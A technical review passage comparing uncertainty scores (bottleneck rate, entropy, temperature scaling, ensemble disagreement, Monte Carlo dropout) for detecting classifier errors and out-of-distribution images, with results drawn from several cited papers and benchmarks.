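Suppose each code is a single number and the code distribution is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. If the encoder gives an image a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the rate is

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²).

Two images can have codes with the same standard deviation, 0.5, but different means, 0 and 3. Their rates are then 0.32 and 4.82. If there are two classes and the decoder's logit gap between them is 4z, the first image gets an average probability of 0.5 for each class and a predictive entropy of 0.69. The second gets a probability of 0.99995 for one class and an entropy of 0.0005. Entropy therefore ranks the first image as more suspect because its class is ambiguous, while the rate ranks the second as more suspect because its code is unusual.

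The rate depends both on how unusual an image is and on how precisely the encoder places it. Narrowing the first code's standard deviation to 0.1 raises its rate from 0.32 to 1.81, although its mean is still at the centre of the code distribution.

### Errors and unfamiliar images on one network

Alemi, Fischer and Dillon (2018), in *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck*, tested both scores on FashionMNIST's pictures of clothing. Each code had three numbers, and the code distribution was a learned mixture of 200 Gaussians. They also trained a plain network with the same main architecture but no bottleneck. The two networks' accuracies were 92.8% and 92.9%. The table gives AUROC figures, and its last column is for the plain network's entropy after dividing the logits by a temperature of 100.

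| Inputs to flag | Bottleneck, entropy | Bottleneck, rate | Plain network, entropy | Plain network, entropy at temperature 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own mistakes | 0.912 | 0.847 | 0.913 | 0.747 |
| Uniform noise | 0.908 | 0.976 | 0.873 | 0.992 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.832 | 0.927 | 0.732 | 0.889 |
| Clothing, mirrored left to right | 0.657 | 0.687 | 0.660 | 0.678 |
| Clothing, upside down | 0.864 | 0.897 | 0.856 | 0.921 |

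In the bottleneck network, entropy detected mistakes better than the rate did, but the rate was better at detecting all four sets of unfamiliar images. The rate's advantage was largest for digits, where it also reduced the false positive rate at 95% true positives from 63.3% to 27.3%. Its advantage on mirrored clothing was only 0.03 in AUROC, but even a good score would have a low AUROC on that test because most garments look much the same in a mirror. The rates of mirrored images differed clearly from those of the originals only for sandals, sneakers and ankle boots. A score that flagged all mirrored shoes perfectly and did no better than chance on the other seven classes would have an AUROC of 0.65.

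Alemi and colleagues found garments with low rates but high entropy, for which the network often split its prediction equally between two classes. They also found a handbag with an unusually long handle that had a high rate, even though the network was certain of the correct label. Using another version of the network, with two numbers per code, they ranked 10,000 ordinary and 10,000 upside-down test images by rate. Only five of the top ten were upside down. The others were two pictures that each showed two pairs of trousers, two unusual coats, and a sandal that the network had labelled as a sneaker. Flagging odd but correctly labelled trousers lowers the AUROC for error detection and counts as a false alarm in OOD detection.

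Alemi and colleagues judge that a majority of the images the network misclassified most confidently were arguably mislabeled in the dataset, so the network's predictions for them may have been right. Neither score can be expected to flag a correct prediction as an error, so these images lower the measured performance of both.

The gap between entropy and rate on mistakes is too large to be due to the chance selection of test images. With about 720 mistakes among 10,000 images, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.01 or less, and the gap is 0.065. Retraining the network could change the result by more than that, and the published figures don't include a range over repeated runs. They also come from one training set of simple images, and two of the four OOD sets are altered copies of its test images.

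The paper's precision–recall figures call for caution because the calculation probably used scores with the wrong sign. With the digits as the positives, the reported area under the precision–recall curve for the rate is 0.314, although its AUROC is 0.927. Because there are equal numbers of clothing images and digits, guessing would give an area of 0.50, and a perfectly reversed ranking would give 0.307.

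### Why a high temperature has the same effect

The plain network has no rate, but raising its temperature produced a similar trade-off. The AUROC for detecting mistakes fell from 0.913 to 0.747, while the AUROC for detecting digits rose from 0.732 to 0.889. The temperature didn't change the weights or any predicted label, so the trade-off must come from how entropy depends on the logits.

At a temperature of 1, the exponentials in the softmax make small logits almost irrelevant. If the top logit leads the second by 2 and all the others by 10 or more, nearly all the remaining probability goes to the second class. Entropy then depends mainly on the top logit's lead over the second, and a small lead is a useful sign that the predicted label may be wrong.

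At a temperature T far larger than the logits, exp(z/T) is close to 1 + z/T, so every logit matters. With K classes, the maximum softmax probability is approximately

1/K + (z_top − z̄) / (KT),

where z_top is the top logit and z̄ is the average of all the logits. Predictive entropy is approximately log K − V/(2T²), where V is the variance of the logits across classes. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the effect as turning the softmax score back into a score on the logits.

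Three invented images with ten classes show how the ranking changes.

| Image | Logits | Entropy at temperature 1 | Top logit minus average | Variance of logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear shirt | 12, and nine zeros | 0.001 | 10.8 | 13.0 |
| Shirt or coat | 12, 12, and eight zeros | 0.69 | 9.6 | 23.0 |
| Digit | 5, and nine zeros | 0.34 | 4.5 | 2.3 |

At a temperature of 1, entropy ranks the ambiguous garment as the most suspect. At 100, low variance in the logits means high entropy, so the digit becomes the most suspect. The ambiguous garment becomes the least suspect, behind even the clear shirt, because two high logits spread the values more than one does. Maximum softmax probability still ranks the ambiguous garment as slightly more suspect than the clear one. This fits the measurements by Alemi and colleagues, in which the AUROC for mistakes fell only from 0.919 to 0.871 when they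 used maximum softmax probability instead of entropy.

The explanation also works only if unfamiliar images produce a narrow spread of logits. This is plausible because Pearce and colleagues found that unfamiliar images tend to have shorter feature vectors, but the FashionMNIST study does not report the logits.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* uses the same effect in its detector, ODIN, with temperatures of up to 1,000. ODIN also alters each image very slightly to raise its top probability, which tends to rise more for in-distribution images. For one CIFAR-10 network, at a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, ODIN reduced the share of OOD images wrongly accepted from 34.7% to 4.3%. The OOD images were crops from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. According to the survey, the temperature generally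 contributes more to such gains than altering the images does.

A high-temperature score is also competitive with the rate, and it needs no special training. On the plain FashionMNIST network, it detected noise and upside-down clothing better than the bottleneck's rate did, but digits and mirrored clothing worse. The two networks have different features, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the scores.

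### The rate depends on the strength of compression

Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, trained FashionMNIST classifiers with different strengths of compression. The β defined above was about 0.018 for the weakly compressed networks and 0.5 for the strongly compressed ones. With weak compression, the rate detected noise, digits and upside-down clothing with an AUROC of 1.00 on each. With strong compression, its AUROCs were 0.571, 0.667 and 0.527, respectively. A plain network's entropy had AUROCs of 0.935, 0.884 and 0.886.

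Fischer concludes that having a rate does not guarantee good detection. The strongly compressed networks also classified clothing noticeably less accurately, so he suggests that their codes had lost information the task required. A related method, which compares each code with a distribution for its class during training, reached 1.00, 0.944 and 0.907 at the same nominal strength.

Two of the low AUROC figures cannot be correct as published. On digits, the strongly compressed network has a false positive rate of 12.3% at 95% true positives. Any ranking with those rates has an AUROC of at least 0.95 × 0.877, or 0.83, but the table gives 0.667. The same calculation gives a minimum of 0.79 for upside-down clothing, where the table gives 0.527. The plain network's false positive rate on digits was 59.0%, so strong compression did better by that measure. Only the noise result is clearly a failure,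 since its false positive rate of 80.6% is consistent with its low AUROC.

*Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification* (2020) also found that the strength of compression matters, in a different kind of model. Changing it traded off how well the model captured the distribution of images against how accurately it classified them. At intermediate settings, the model's uncertainty estimates compared favourably with those of other classifiers.

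### A bottleneck that failed on CIFAR-10

Apostolopoulou, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) obtained a much worse result for the standard bottleneck in *A Rate-Distortion View of Uncertainty Quantification*. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and used house numbers and CIFAR-100 images as OOD inputs. The bottleneck had eight numbers per code and a mixture of ten Gaussians as its code distribution. Its AUROC, averaged over ten training runs, was 0.715 for house numbers and 0.663 for CIFAR-100, while a plain network reached 0.956 and 0.892. Accuracy does not explain the difference, because the bottleneck network labelled 95.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and the plain one 96.2%.

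A single Gaussian scored 0.906 and 0.746, better than the mixture but worse than the plain network. A single Gaussian can fail because it assigns high probability to codes between classes. Suppose the codes of two classes are centred on −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The single Gaussian that best fits both classes has mean 0 and variance 4.25. A training image at 2 then has a rate of 1.42, while an unfamiliar image at 0 has a rate of 0.95 and so appears more typical.

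Apostolopoulou and colleagues found that the components of their trained mixture grouped images from different classes together, although a mixture could in principle fit both clusters and leave the gap empty. They blame the usual training method, which adjusts the mixture and the rest of the network at the same time.

Their remedy, the Distance Aware Bottleneck, replaces the mixture with a codebook, a list of separate Gaussians. Training repeats four steps:

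1. Adjust the encoder and decoder, keeping the codebook fixed.
2. Assign each training image to the codebook entries, with higher probability for entries whose divergence from the image's own Gaussian is small.
3. Move the entries closer to the images assigned to them.
4. Update how often training images use each entry.

The score for a new image is its average divergence from the entries, weighted by the same assignment probabilities. In the two-cluster example, with one entry per cluster, an image at 2 has a score of almost 0 and an image at 0 has a score of 8. The decoder cannot reliably label the image at 0, so a high score can indicate an unfamiliar image or a likely mistake.

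| Method (trained on CIFAR-10) | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Own mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.956 | 0.892 | not reported |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.970 | 0.916 | 0.951 |
| Standard bottleneck, mixture of ten | 0.715 | 0.663 | not reported |
| Standard bottleneck, single Gaussian | 0.906 | 0.746 | not reported |
| Codebook with ten entries | 0.986 | 0.922 | 0.930 |

The codebook had the best AUROC on both OOD sets, and the ensemble was better at detecting mistakes. Each method was tested on its own mistakes, so differences in the last column could reflect the networks as well as the scores. Apostolopoulou and colleagues compared scores within the codebook network, but only for OOD detection. The codebook distance beat the network's entropy, 0.986 to 0.964 on house numbers and 0.922 to 0.891 on CIFAR-100. They computed the entropy from a single random code per image,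 which adds noise and may have worsened its results.

The codebook's results also depended on the strength of compression. With β = 0.001 the AUROC for CIFAR-100 was 0.922, but with β = 0.0001 it was 0.70, because the training images' Gaussians no longer had to stay close to the codebook. Fischer's failures came from too much compression. The two results are compatible because even the weaker of the two compression settings in his detection results, 0.018, is above the whole range tested for the codebook, but the networks and data differ too much to infer a single best value. Differences in compression, along with the harder images and the smaller mixture, might also help explain why the bottleneck succeeded on clothing but failed on CIFAR-10.

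On ImageNet, the codebook scored 0.868 for detecting mistakes and 0.743 for detecting a set of 2,000 OOD images, compared with 0.861 and 0.642 for an ensemble. However, Apostolopoulou and colleagues trained the codebook differently for each task. To detect mistakes, they built it only from correctly classified training images and added a loss that pushed misclassified ones away from it. To detect OOD images, they built it from all training images, without that loss. The results therefore do not show that one trained codebook does well on both tasks at this scale.

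The table of results for mistakes on CIFAR-10 omits the standard bottleneck, whose rate detected OOD images poorly. If that rate had also ranked mistakes well, the result would be the reverse of the pattern on FashionMNIST. No study seems to have reported a rate that detects errors well and OOD inputs badly, and the published comparison of rate and entropy on both tasks, by Alemi and colleagues, shows the opposite.

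### Disagreement within an ensemble

A similar split appears between scores computed from several networks. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) trained ensembles of 100 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and compared total uncertainty with mutual information, which measures disagreement between the networks.

For mistakes, they report the area under the precision–recall curve, where guessing gives a value equal to the error rate. Disagreement did worst on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, where the error rate was 6.2%, it scored 0.368, compared with 0.411 for predictive entropy and 0.439 for the maximum softmax probability. In the same order, the values were 0.576, 0.640 and 0.672 on CIFAR-100, and 0.718, 0.748 and 0.765 on Tiny ImageNet. Disagreement probably did worse because it leaves out ambiguity that all the networks agree on, and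 ambiguous images are often mislabelled.

These comparisons are fair within one ensemble because every score ranks the same mistakes, but the area can be misleading when comparing different classifiers. Single CIFAR-10 networks had a higher area than the ensemble, at 0.482 against 0.439, partly because they made more mistakes. Malinin and colleagues therefore prefer the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much the error rate falls as a person takes over the most suspect inputs. Random selection scores 0 and perfect selection scores 100. The ensemble scored higher on this ratio, at 86.8 against 84.6 for the single networks.

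For OOD detection, they report AUROC.

| Training data | OOD images | Total uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes | 0.945 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.918 | 0.914 |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes | 0.824 | 0.884 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.766 | 0.817 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Scenes | 0.697 | 0.693 |
| Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 0.752 | 0.788 |

Disagreement was clearly better in three of the six pairs and marginally worse in the other three. Malinin and colleagues point out that if the training data contain few ambiguous images, there is little ambiguity to subtract, so the two scores should perform almost equally. That fits the CIFAR-10 results, but it does not explain why disagreement helped the Tiny ImageNet ensemble with CIFAR-100 images but not with scenes.

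They also trained single networks to reproduce the whole spread of an ensemble's predictions. In these networks, disagreement detected OOD inputs better than total uncertainty did for all six pairs of datasets, but it detected mistakes worse than the maximum softmax probability did on all three datasets. Some of the OOD gains were tiny, such as 0.888 against 0.886 for CIFAR-10 networks tested on Tiny ImageNet.

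The comparisons by Alemi and colleagues and Malinin and colleagues keep the classifier fixed and cover both tasks, but together they use only four training sets, all of small images. Malinin and colleagues built only one ensemble of 100 networks for each training set, so they give no range for the ensemble's figures. A difference as small as 0.004 could easily change sign with a new ensemble. The gains of 0.05 and 0.06 on CIFAR-100 are less likely to be due to chance.

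## Tests of Monte Carlo dropout

Malinin and colleagues trained 100 networks for each of their ensembles. Monte Carlo dropout instead runs one network many times, switching off a different random set of units, called a mask, each time. The runs share the same trained weights, so they are less independent than the members of an ensemble. This is a reason to expect dropout to be good at finding errors and poor at finding out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Experiments support this for some scores and networks, but tests on ImageNet showed the reverse.

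### What the spread of the runs measures

Suppose a network with two classes, A and B, uses dropout at a rate of 0.5 just before its last layer. The logit gap (A's logit minus B's) is a sum of contributions from the features. In each run, the mask removes about half of them, and the network doubles the rest to keep the average gap the same.

If 32 features each contribute 0.25 in favour of A, the gap averages 8 and has a standard deviation of √32 × 0.25, or about 1.4. For an image on the boundary between the classes, 16 features might favour A and 16 favour B. The standard deviation is still 1.4, but the average gap is 0, so the label depends on the mask. The table gives five invented runs for each of four images.

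| Image | Logit gap in each run | Probability of A in each run | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, on the boundary | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 0.12, 0.27, 0.50, 0.73, 0.88 | 0.693 | 0.176 |
| Familiar, fairly clear | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.50, 0.73, 0.88, 0.95, 0.98 | 0.487 | 0.103 |
| Unfamiliar, strong features of class A | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0.998, 0.999, 0.9997, 0.9999, 0.99995 | 0.006 | 0.0005 |
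| Unfamiliar, weak features | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 | 0.50, 0.62, 0.73, 0.82, 0.88 | 0.602 | 0.046 |

Both scores are highest for the image on the boundary. Classifiers make many of their errors near boundaries, so dropout should rank errors well. Gal and Ghahramani's rotated digit fits this account, since its probabilities varied widely between runs at the angles where the label changed.

An example of an unfamiliar image with strong features is a fire engine that a colour-based classifier mistakes for a tomato. Training discarded the features that would distinguish the two, and a dropout mask cannot restore them. Every run therefore has strong evidence for "tomato", and both scores are as low as they would be for a clear image of a tomato.

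Each contribution to the evidence is half as large for the unfamiliar image with weak features as for the fairly clear familiar one, so the average gap and its spread are also halved. Predictive entropy rises from 0.487 to 0.602 because the evidence is weaker, but mutual information falls from 0.103 to 0.046 because the runs differ less. Pearce and colleagues found that unfamiliar images tend to produce weak features. With dropout, mutual information could therefore detect unfamiliar inputs less well than predictive entropy does, even though it is the score meant for them.

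Masks in earlier layers also vary the features, which makes the calculation harder. But the runs still share one set of learned filters. Nguyen, Lu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Out of Distribution Data Detection Using Dropout Bayesian Neural Networks* that dropout tends to sample networks close to a single solution instead of the full range of networks that would fit the data.

### Spread where training data are missing

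Ideally, the runs would disagree more as inputs move away from the training data. Malinin and Gales (2018) point out in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* that this is hard to guarantee in large networks, because how the runs disagree depends on the approximation used to generate them.

Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, calculated the spread for a model simple enough to solve exactly. Its output is the sum of K weights, each of which dropout removes with probability p, and training fits this sum to a set of numbers with average ȳ. If all the weights converge to the same value, the variance between runs is

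K p(1 − p) ȳ² / (K(1 − p) + p)².

For K = 500, p = 0.2 and ȳ = 10, the formula gives a variance of 0.050, and the trained model had a variance of 0.058. At p = 0.5, the figures were 0.199 and 0.214. The variance depends on the dropout rate, the size of the model and the magnitude of the output. The number of training examples does not appear in the formula, so the variance does not shrink as data accumulate. Verdoja and Kyrki saw similar behaviour in a small network with several layers. When the right output was the same for every input, the variance could fall to zero, because training set the weights to zero and stored the answer in a constant that dropout does not affect.

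A more direct test is to leave a gap in the training data and see whether the spread widens there. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, did this with a wavy curve, using 15, 50 or 150 training points and none in the middle of the range. They compared three models:

- a dropout network with two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.15
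- a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole curves
- a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights and draws many sets of weights from it.

The predictions of the Gaussian process and the Bayesian network became less certain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The spread of the dropout network's predictions stayed roughly constant across the range, and was sometimes smaller in the gap than where there was data. In a test with two input variables, the dropout network's predictions were far off in a region without training points, but their spread was again no larger there.

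Retraining the dropout network from different random starting weights changed its average curve, but the spread of its predictions stayed flat across inputs. When Djupskås and colleagues pooled the runs of several such networks, the uncertainty widened in the gap and beyond the data. Separately trained networks differ most where no data constrain them, and applying different dropout masks to one network does not produce that difference. The pooled uncertainty was even closer to that of the Bayesian models when the networks were trained without dropout.

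These were tiny networks that predicted numbers rather than classes, and Djupskås and colleagues write that further experiments are needed before fully rejecting the method. In a classifier, a constant spread in the logit gap would still produce a varying score, because the softmax converts that spread into large differences in probability near a class boundary and tiny ones far from it. The score would then depend on the distance to the boundary, not on the amount of nearby training data.

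The network's activation function also matters. *Stationary Activations for Uncertainty Calibration in Deep Learning* (Meronen, Irwanto and Solin, 2020) replaced the ReLU with functions whose response fades for large inputs, and kept dropout as the source of uncertainty. The resulting networks behaved more like Gaussian processes, which return to their initial uncertainty away from the data. A flat spread therefore depends partly on the network, not on dropout alone.

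### Both tasks on ImageNet

A claim that dropout is "poor at OOD detection" could mean that its AUROC is low, or that it does worse than the ordinary softmax output. The comparison with softmax is a better measure of dropout itself, because AUROC also depends on how difficult the test images are.

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, made that comparison for networks trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Their OOD images came from other classes in ImageNet-21k, a larger collection. For each network and score, they sorted these unknown classes by average confidence, from lowest to highest. They chose 11 groups of 1,000 classes, from level 0, the easiest to detect, to level 10, the hardest. The dropout score was the predictive entropy computed from 30 runs.

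Dropout detected unknown classes better than the maximum softmax probability did, though the gain shrank as difficulty increased. MobileNets (small convolutional networks) gained more at the easier levels, but vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches) gained more at the harder ones.

This comparison both adds the masks and replaces the maximum softmax probability with entropy, so Galil and colleagues also tested the entropy of a single ordinary run. Entropy alone was better than the maximum softmax probability in most cases, with a positive median gain at every level except 7, 8 and 9. Dropout was slightly better than entropy alone at most levels, again mainly the easier ones, although a few networks gained or lost a lot. So part of dropout's advantage came from entropy, which needs only one run. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022),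 an earlier version of this work that tested three architectures, also concluded that entropy could not explain all of the gain.

Galil and colleagues rebuilt the groups of unknown classes for each score so that they would not test dropout on classes chosen because they were hard for softmax. The two scores were therefore tested on different classes at the same level, and the gains were not measured on one fixed set of images.

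The same three researchers tested how well dropout detects errors in a companion paper, *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023). They again used the predictive entropy of 30 runs, on ImageNet versions of MobileNetV2, MobileNetV3 and VGG, an older convolutional network. Dropout consistently gave a lower AUROC for misclassification detection than the softmax output did. The paper notes that Geifman and El-Yaniv found in 2017 that dropout underperformed on in-distribution inputs.

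For MobileNets, which appear in both tests, dropout improved the detection of unknown classes but worsened the detection of errors. This contradicts the claim that dropout detects errors well and OOD inputs poorly.

Entropy may explain part of the reversal. Suppose a network gives one image a top probability of 0.6 and the remaining 0.4 to a single other class. It gives another image the same top probability but divides the 0.4 equally among 400 classes. If the probabilities are right, both predictions have a 40% chance of being wrong, so an error score should rank the images equally. But their entropies are 0.67 and 3.07, so entropy separates images that are equally likely to be misclassified. This separation could help detect images from unknown classes, if the network tends to spread their probability over many labels.

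### Predictive entropy and mutual information

The ImageNet tests used only predictive entropy, but the same runs can yield several scores. Jaeger and colleagues, for example, define separate dropout scores based on the average entropy of the individual runs, on mutual information and on the largest averaged logit.

In *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared three scores from the same dropout runs. They trained classifiers on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten land-use classes, and used two collections of aerial scenes, UCM and AID, as OOD images. The classifiers, a transformer called Spikformer and a convolutional ResNet19, were spiking networks, whose units communicate through brief pulses.

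For the dropout version, Anumasa and colleagues trained new final classification layers with a dropout rate of 0.2 and froze the rest of the network. They ran each image through these layers 20 times. The table shows the average AUROC for OOD detection over five trained networks, with an ensemble of five ordinary networks in the last column.

| Network and OOD images | Ordinary network, maximum softmax probability | Dropout, maximum softmax probability | Dropout, predictive entropy | Dropout, mutual information | Ensemble, mutual information |
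|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spikformer, UCM | 0.895 | 0.921 | 0.923 | 0.859 | 0.952 |
| Spikformer, AID | 0.906 | 0.937 | 0.939 | 0.857 | 0.956 |
| ResNet19, UCM | 0.890 | 0.889 | 0.891 | 0.882 | 0.918 |
| ResNet19, AID | 0.900 | 0.903 | 0.905 | 0.896 | 0.929 |

With Spikformer, dropout did better than the ordinary network when scored by maximum probability or predictive entropy, but worse when scored by mutual information. Mutual information did 0.06 to 0.08 worse than entropy, a gap far larger than the variation between training runs. With ResNet19, all the dropout scores differed from the baseline by no more than that variation.

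The gain attributed to dropout on Spikformer may have come from the new final layers instead. Anumasa and colleagues did not report results from running those layers once without dropout masks. This doubt does not apply to the gap between predictive entropy and mutual information, because both scores come from the same runs.

The ensemble's mutual information was much better than dropout's, and about as good as the ensemble's own maximum softmax probability. Shared features alone don't seem to explain why dropout did worse, although its runs share frozen features and the ensemble's networks do not. Anumasa and colleagues also tested a Laplace approximation on the last layer, which shares all its features too. With Spikformer, its mutual information scored 0.930 on UCM and 0.939 on AID, better than its maximum softmax probability at 0.915 and 0.925.

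Shared features alone therefore cannot explain the poor result, and the kind of variation also matters. A Laplace approximation varies the weights more in directions that the training data constrain less, so an input with unusual features can produce more disagreement. Dropout removes features at a fixed rate, and the effect of removing a feature is proportional to how strongly it is active. If unfamiliar images activate the features weakly, dropout changes the output little, as in the invented example. Anumasa and colleagues did not measure feature strength, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

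Ray also used dropout as a baseline for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with a rate of 0.5 before the last layer, 20 runs and mutual information as the score. The AUROC was 0.875 for house numbers and 0.839 for selected CIFAR-100 classes, compared with 0.859 and 0.827 for the maximum softmax probability of an ordinary network. These small gains are weak evidence for mutual information, because the dropout network also classified CIFAR-10 test images more accurately (93.0% compared with 87.1%), and more accurate networks usually detect OOD inputs better. A fair test would compare mutual information with the softmax output of the same dropout network.

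Dropout can also outperform every alternative tested and still perform poorly. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) tests detectors for brain–computer interfaces, which recognise imagined movements from recordings of brain activity. Dropout had the highest AUROC, by a statistically significant margin. Its median was 0.737 on one dataset but only 0.597 on another, where the study's statistical model estimated 0.554 for the softmax baseline. At 0.597, dropout would rank a random OOD recording below a random familiar one about 40% of the time.

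### Which layers have dropout

If dropout is used only in the last layers, every run computes the same features in the earlier ones. Dropout throughout the network could reveal more, because the extracted features could also differ between runs. Verdoja and Kyrki give another reason to use dropout earlier in the network. Dropout just before a final linear layer produces a spread proportional to the size of the output, and adding non-linear layers after the dropout can weaken this effect.

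The available experiments do not show a clear advantage for one placement. *Know Where To Drop Your Weights* (2020) tests a variant that switches off random weights instead of units, and only in selected layers, to reduce the computation needed for repeated runs. On networks trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as OOD images and predictive entropy as the score, the AUROC was 0.883 at the setting that required the most computation and 0.896 at the one that required the least, both with a drop probability of 0.1. Restricting dropout to fewer layers therefore did not reduce detection performance in this test. House numbers are very different from CIFAR-10 images, though, and detection on a harder OOD set might depend more on variation in the early layers.

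To look for useful variation inside a digit classifier, Nguyen and colleagues applied dropout before every layer, at a rate of 0.1, and recorded each layer's output in 32 runs. They first measured the straight-line distance between the last layer's outputs. After ten passes through the training data, the outputs were closer together for printed letters than for digits, so by this measure, the unfamiliar letters looked less suspect. This happened because the output vectors were shorter for letters. When Nguyen and colleagues measured the angle between the outputs instead, the letters had the larger spread.

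This agrees with the invented example, in which weak features reduce the disagreement between runs. It also means the runs contain information about unfamiliarity that the usual scores don't capture. To test how useful this information was, Nguyen and colleagues trained a simple detector on the maximum softmax probability, predictive entropy and mutual information, and then added the largest angular difference in each layer. With a training set of 1,000 digits and 1,000 pictures of clothing, the addition raised the detector's AUROC on Japanese characters from 0.969 to 0.979.

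The gain was larger for a network that identified six European languages. For a detector trained on 100 texts in those languages and 100 in Basque, AUROC on other unfamiliar languages rose from 0.888 to 0.926. All these detectors needed some OOD examples, which a deployed system may not have.

Their malware classifier had dropout only in its final layers. Adding the angular differences raised the AUROC by 0.004 for new families of malware and by 0.056 for a collection of Brazilian malware. Both tests used the same type of detector and 100 examples of each kind. The size of the gain therefore depended on the OOD data even when the dropout placement was the same. To isolate the effect of placement, an experiment would have to vary it on one task while keeping the accuracy and the OOD inputs fixed.

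### Which unfamiliar inputs dropout misses

Dropout should be least useful for unfamiliar inputs that have strong features of a known class. The ImageNet results partly support this. Galil and colleagues defined the hardest classes as those that received the highest confidence from a score, and dropout's average advantage was smallest on those classes. One of them was the viceroy butterfly, which closely resembles the monarch, an ImageNet class. Every network in their study labelled more than half of the viceroy images as monarchs. Dropout masks that weaken evidence for "monarch" affect both butterflies in much the same way. This account does not explain why the vision transformers gained more from dropout at the harder levels.

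An input can also be hard for dropout to detect without resembling the training classes. Anumasa and colleagues tested two more sets of satellite images, a "near" set whose classes overlap with those in EuroSAT and a "far" set whose classes have no counterpart there. For Spikformer, the AUROC of dropout's mutual information fell from 0.783 on the near set to 0.724 on the far one, while the ensemble's rose from 0.905 to 0.937. For ResNet19, however, dropout did better on the far set (0.927) than on the near one (0.886). In Ray's comparison, dropout did slightly worse than softmax on random noise (0.905 against 0.914), although the dropout network was more accurate and noise has little in common with any photograph.

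The claim that dropout is poor at OOD detection is therefore best supported for mutual information on networks like Spikformer, where the ordinary softmax output did better. For predictive entropy, the ImageNet and satellite results mostly show a gain over softmax or no clear difference. The claim that dropout is good at finding errors has less support. It is plausible for errors near class boundaries, but an ordinary softmax output is also uncertain there, and on ImageNet softmax ranked errors better than dropout without repeated runs. Neither Ray nor Anumasa and colleagues report misclassification detection, so their results do not show whether dropout's mutual information is any better at it.

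## Benchmarks across many methods and datasets

Most of the comparisons so far used a few networks trained on small images. Larger benchmarks can show whether a score's advantage carries over to other datasets and networks. Their rankings also depend on what researchers count as a success and which unfamiliar images they choose.

### One protocol for several kinds of failure

Jaeger and colleagues tested scores from several research traditions on one task, which was to flag inputs that the classifier gets wrong for any reason. They trained classifiers on six datasets, including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers and wildlife photographs from camera traps. The test inputs were of four kinds:

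- ordinary test images
- images from unfamiliar sub-classes of known classes, such as a new breed of ape
- corrupted images, with 15 types of corruption at five strengths
- images from new classes, which the classifier always gets wrong.

The scores included the maximum softmax probability, predictive entropy, the largest logit and several scores computed from 50 dropout runs. ConfidNet, designed for misclassification detection, trains an extra network to estimate the probability of the true class. The Mahalanobis distance comes from OOD detection and measures how far an image's features lie from the class averages, allowing for how much the features normally vary. Jaeger and colleagues tested both this distance and the maximum softmax probability on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

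They ranked methods by AURC, the average error rate among the inputs the system keeps. The table gives some of their CIFAR-100 results, multiplied by 1,000. Lower is better, and the last three columns show results for new classes.

| Network and score | Ordinary images | New sub-classes | Corrupted | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, softmax | 70.2 | 230 | 289 | 312 | 533 | 321 |
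| Convolutional, dropout softmax | 67.0 | 217 | 269 | 311 | 546 | 318 |
| Convolutional, dropout mutual information | 76.9 | 221 | 282 | 313 | 535 | 302 |
| Convolutional, largest logit | 87.6 | 233 | 312 | 318 | 544 | 270 |
| Convolutional, ConfidNet | 72.7 | 232 | 290 | 321 | 552 | 285 |
| Transformer, softmax | 14.2 | 70.0 | 69.0 | 238 | 456 | 255 |
| Transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 21.4 | 158 | 83.4 | 219 | 470 | 222 |

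Figures from different columns are not comparable, because the share of failures differs between tests. If a classifier is right on half the inputs, even a perfect ranking has an AURC of 153 on this scale, because any threshold that accepts more than half the inputs must accept some failures.

No published method beat the softmax baselines on every kind of data tested. The maximum softmax probability, from a single run or averaged over dropout runs, was the best or nearly best score on ordinary images, new sub-classes and corrupted images. ConfidNet and two other methods that learn a confidence score did not reliably beat it, even on the kinds of data they were designed for.

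Scores from OOD detection did best mainly on new classes that differ greatly from the training classes. Jaeger and colleagues write that when the new classes were similar, the Mahalanobis distance came first only for the transformer trained on house numbers. In their table, however, it also has the lowest AURC when the transformer trained on CIFAR-100 is tested on CIFAR-10 images. Its large gain on Tiny ImageNet is less impressive because the transformer was pretrained on ImageNet, from which Tiny ImageNet is drawn.

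Dropout had mixed results. With convolutional networks, averaging the softmax output over dropout runs lowered the AURC on the ordinary test images of all six datasets. With transformers, it lowered the AURC on five of the six but did worse on all four datasets with new sub-classes. It also raised the transformers' AURC on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 9.8 to 18.2.

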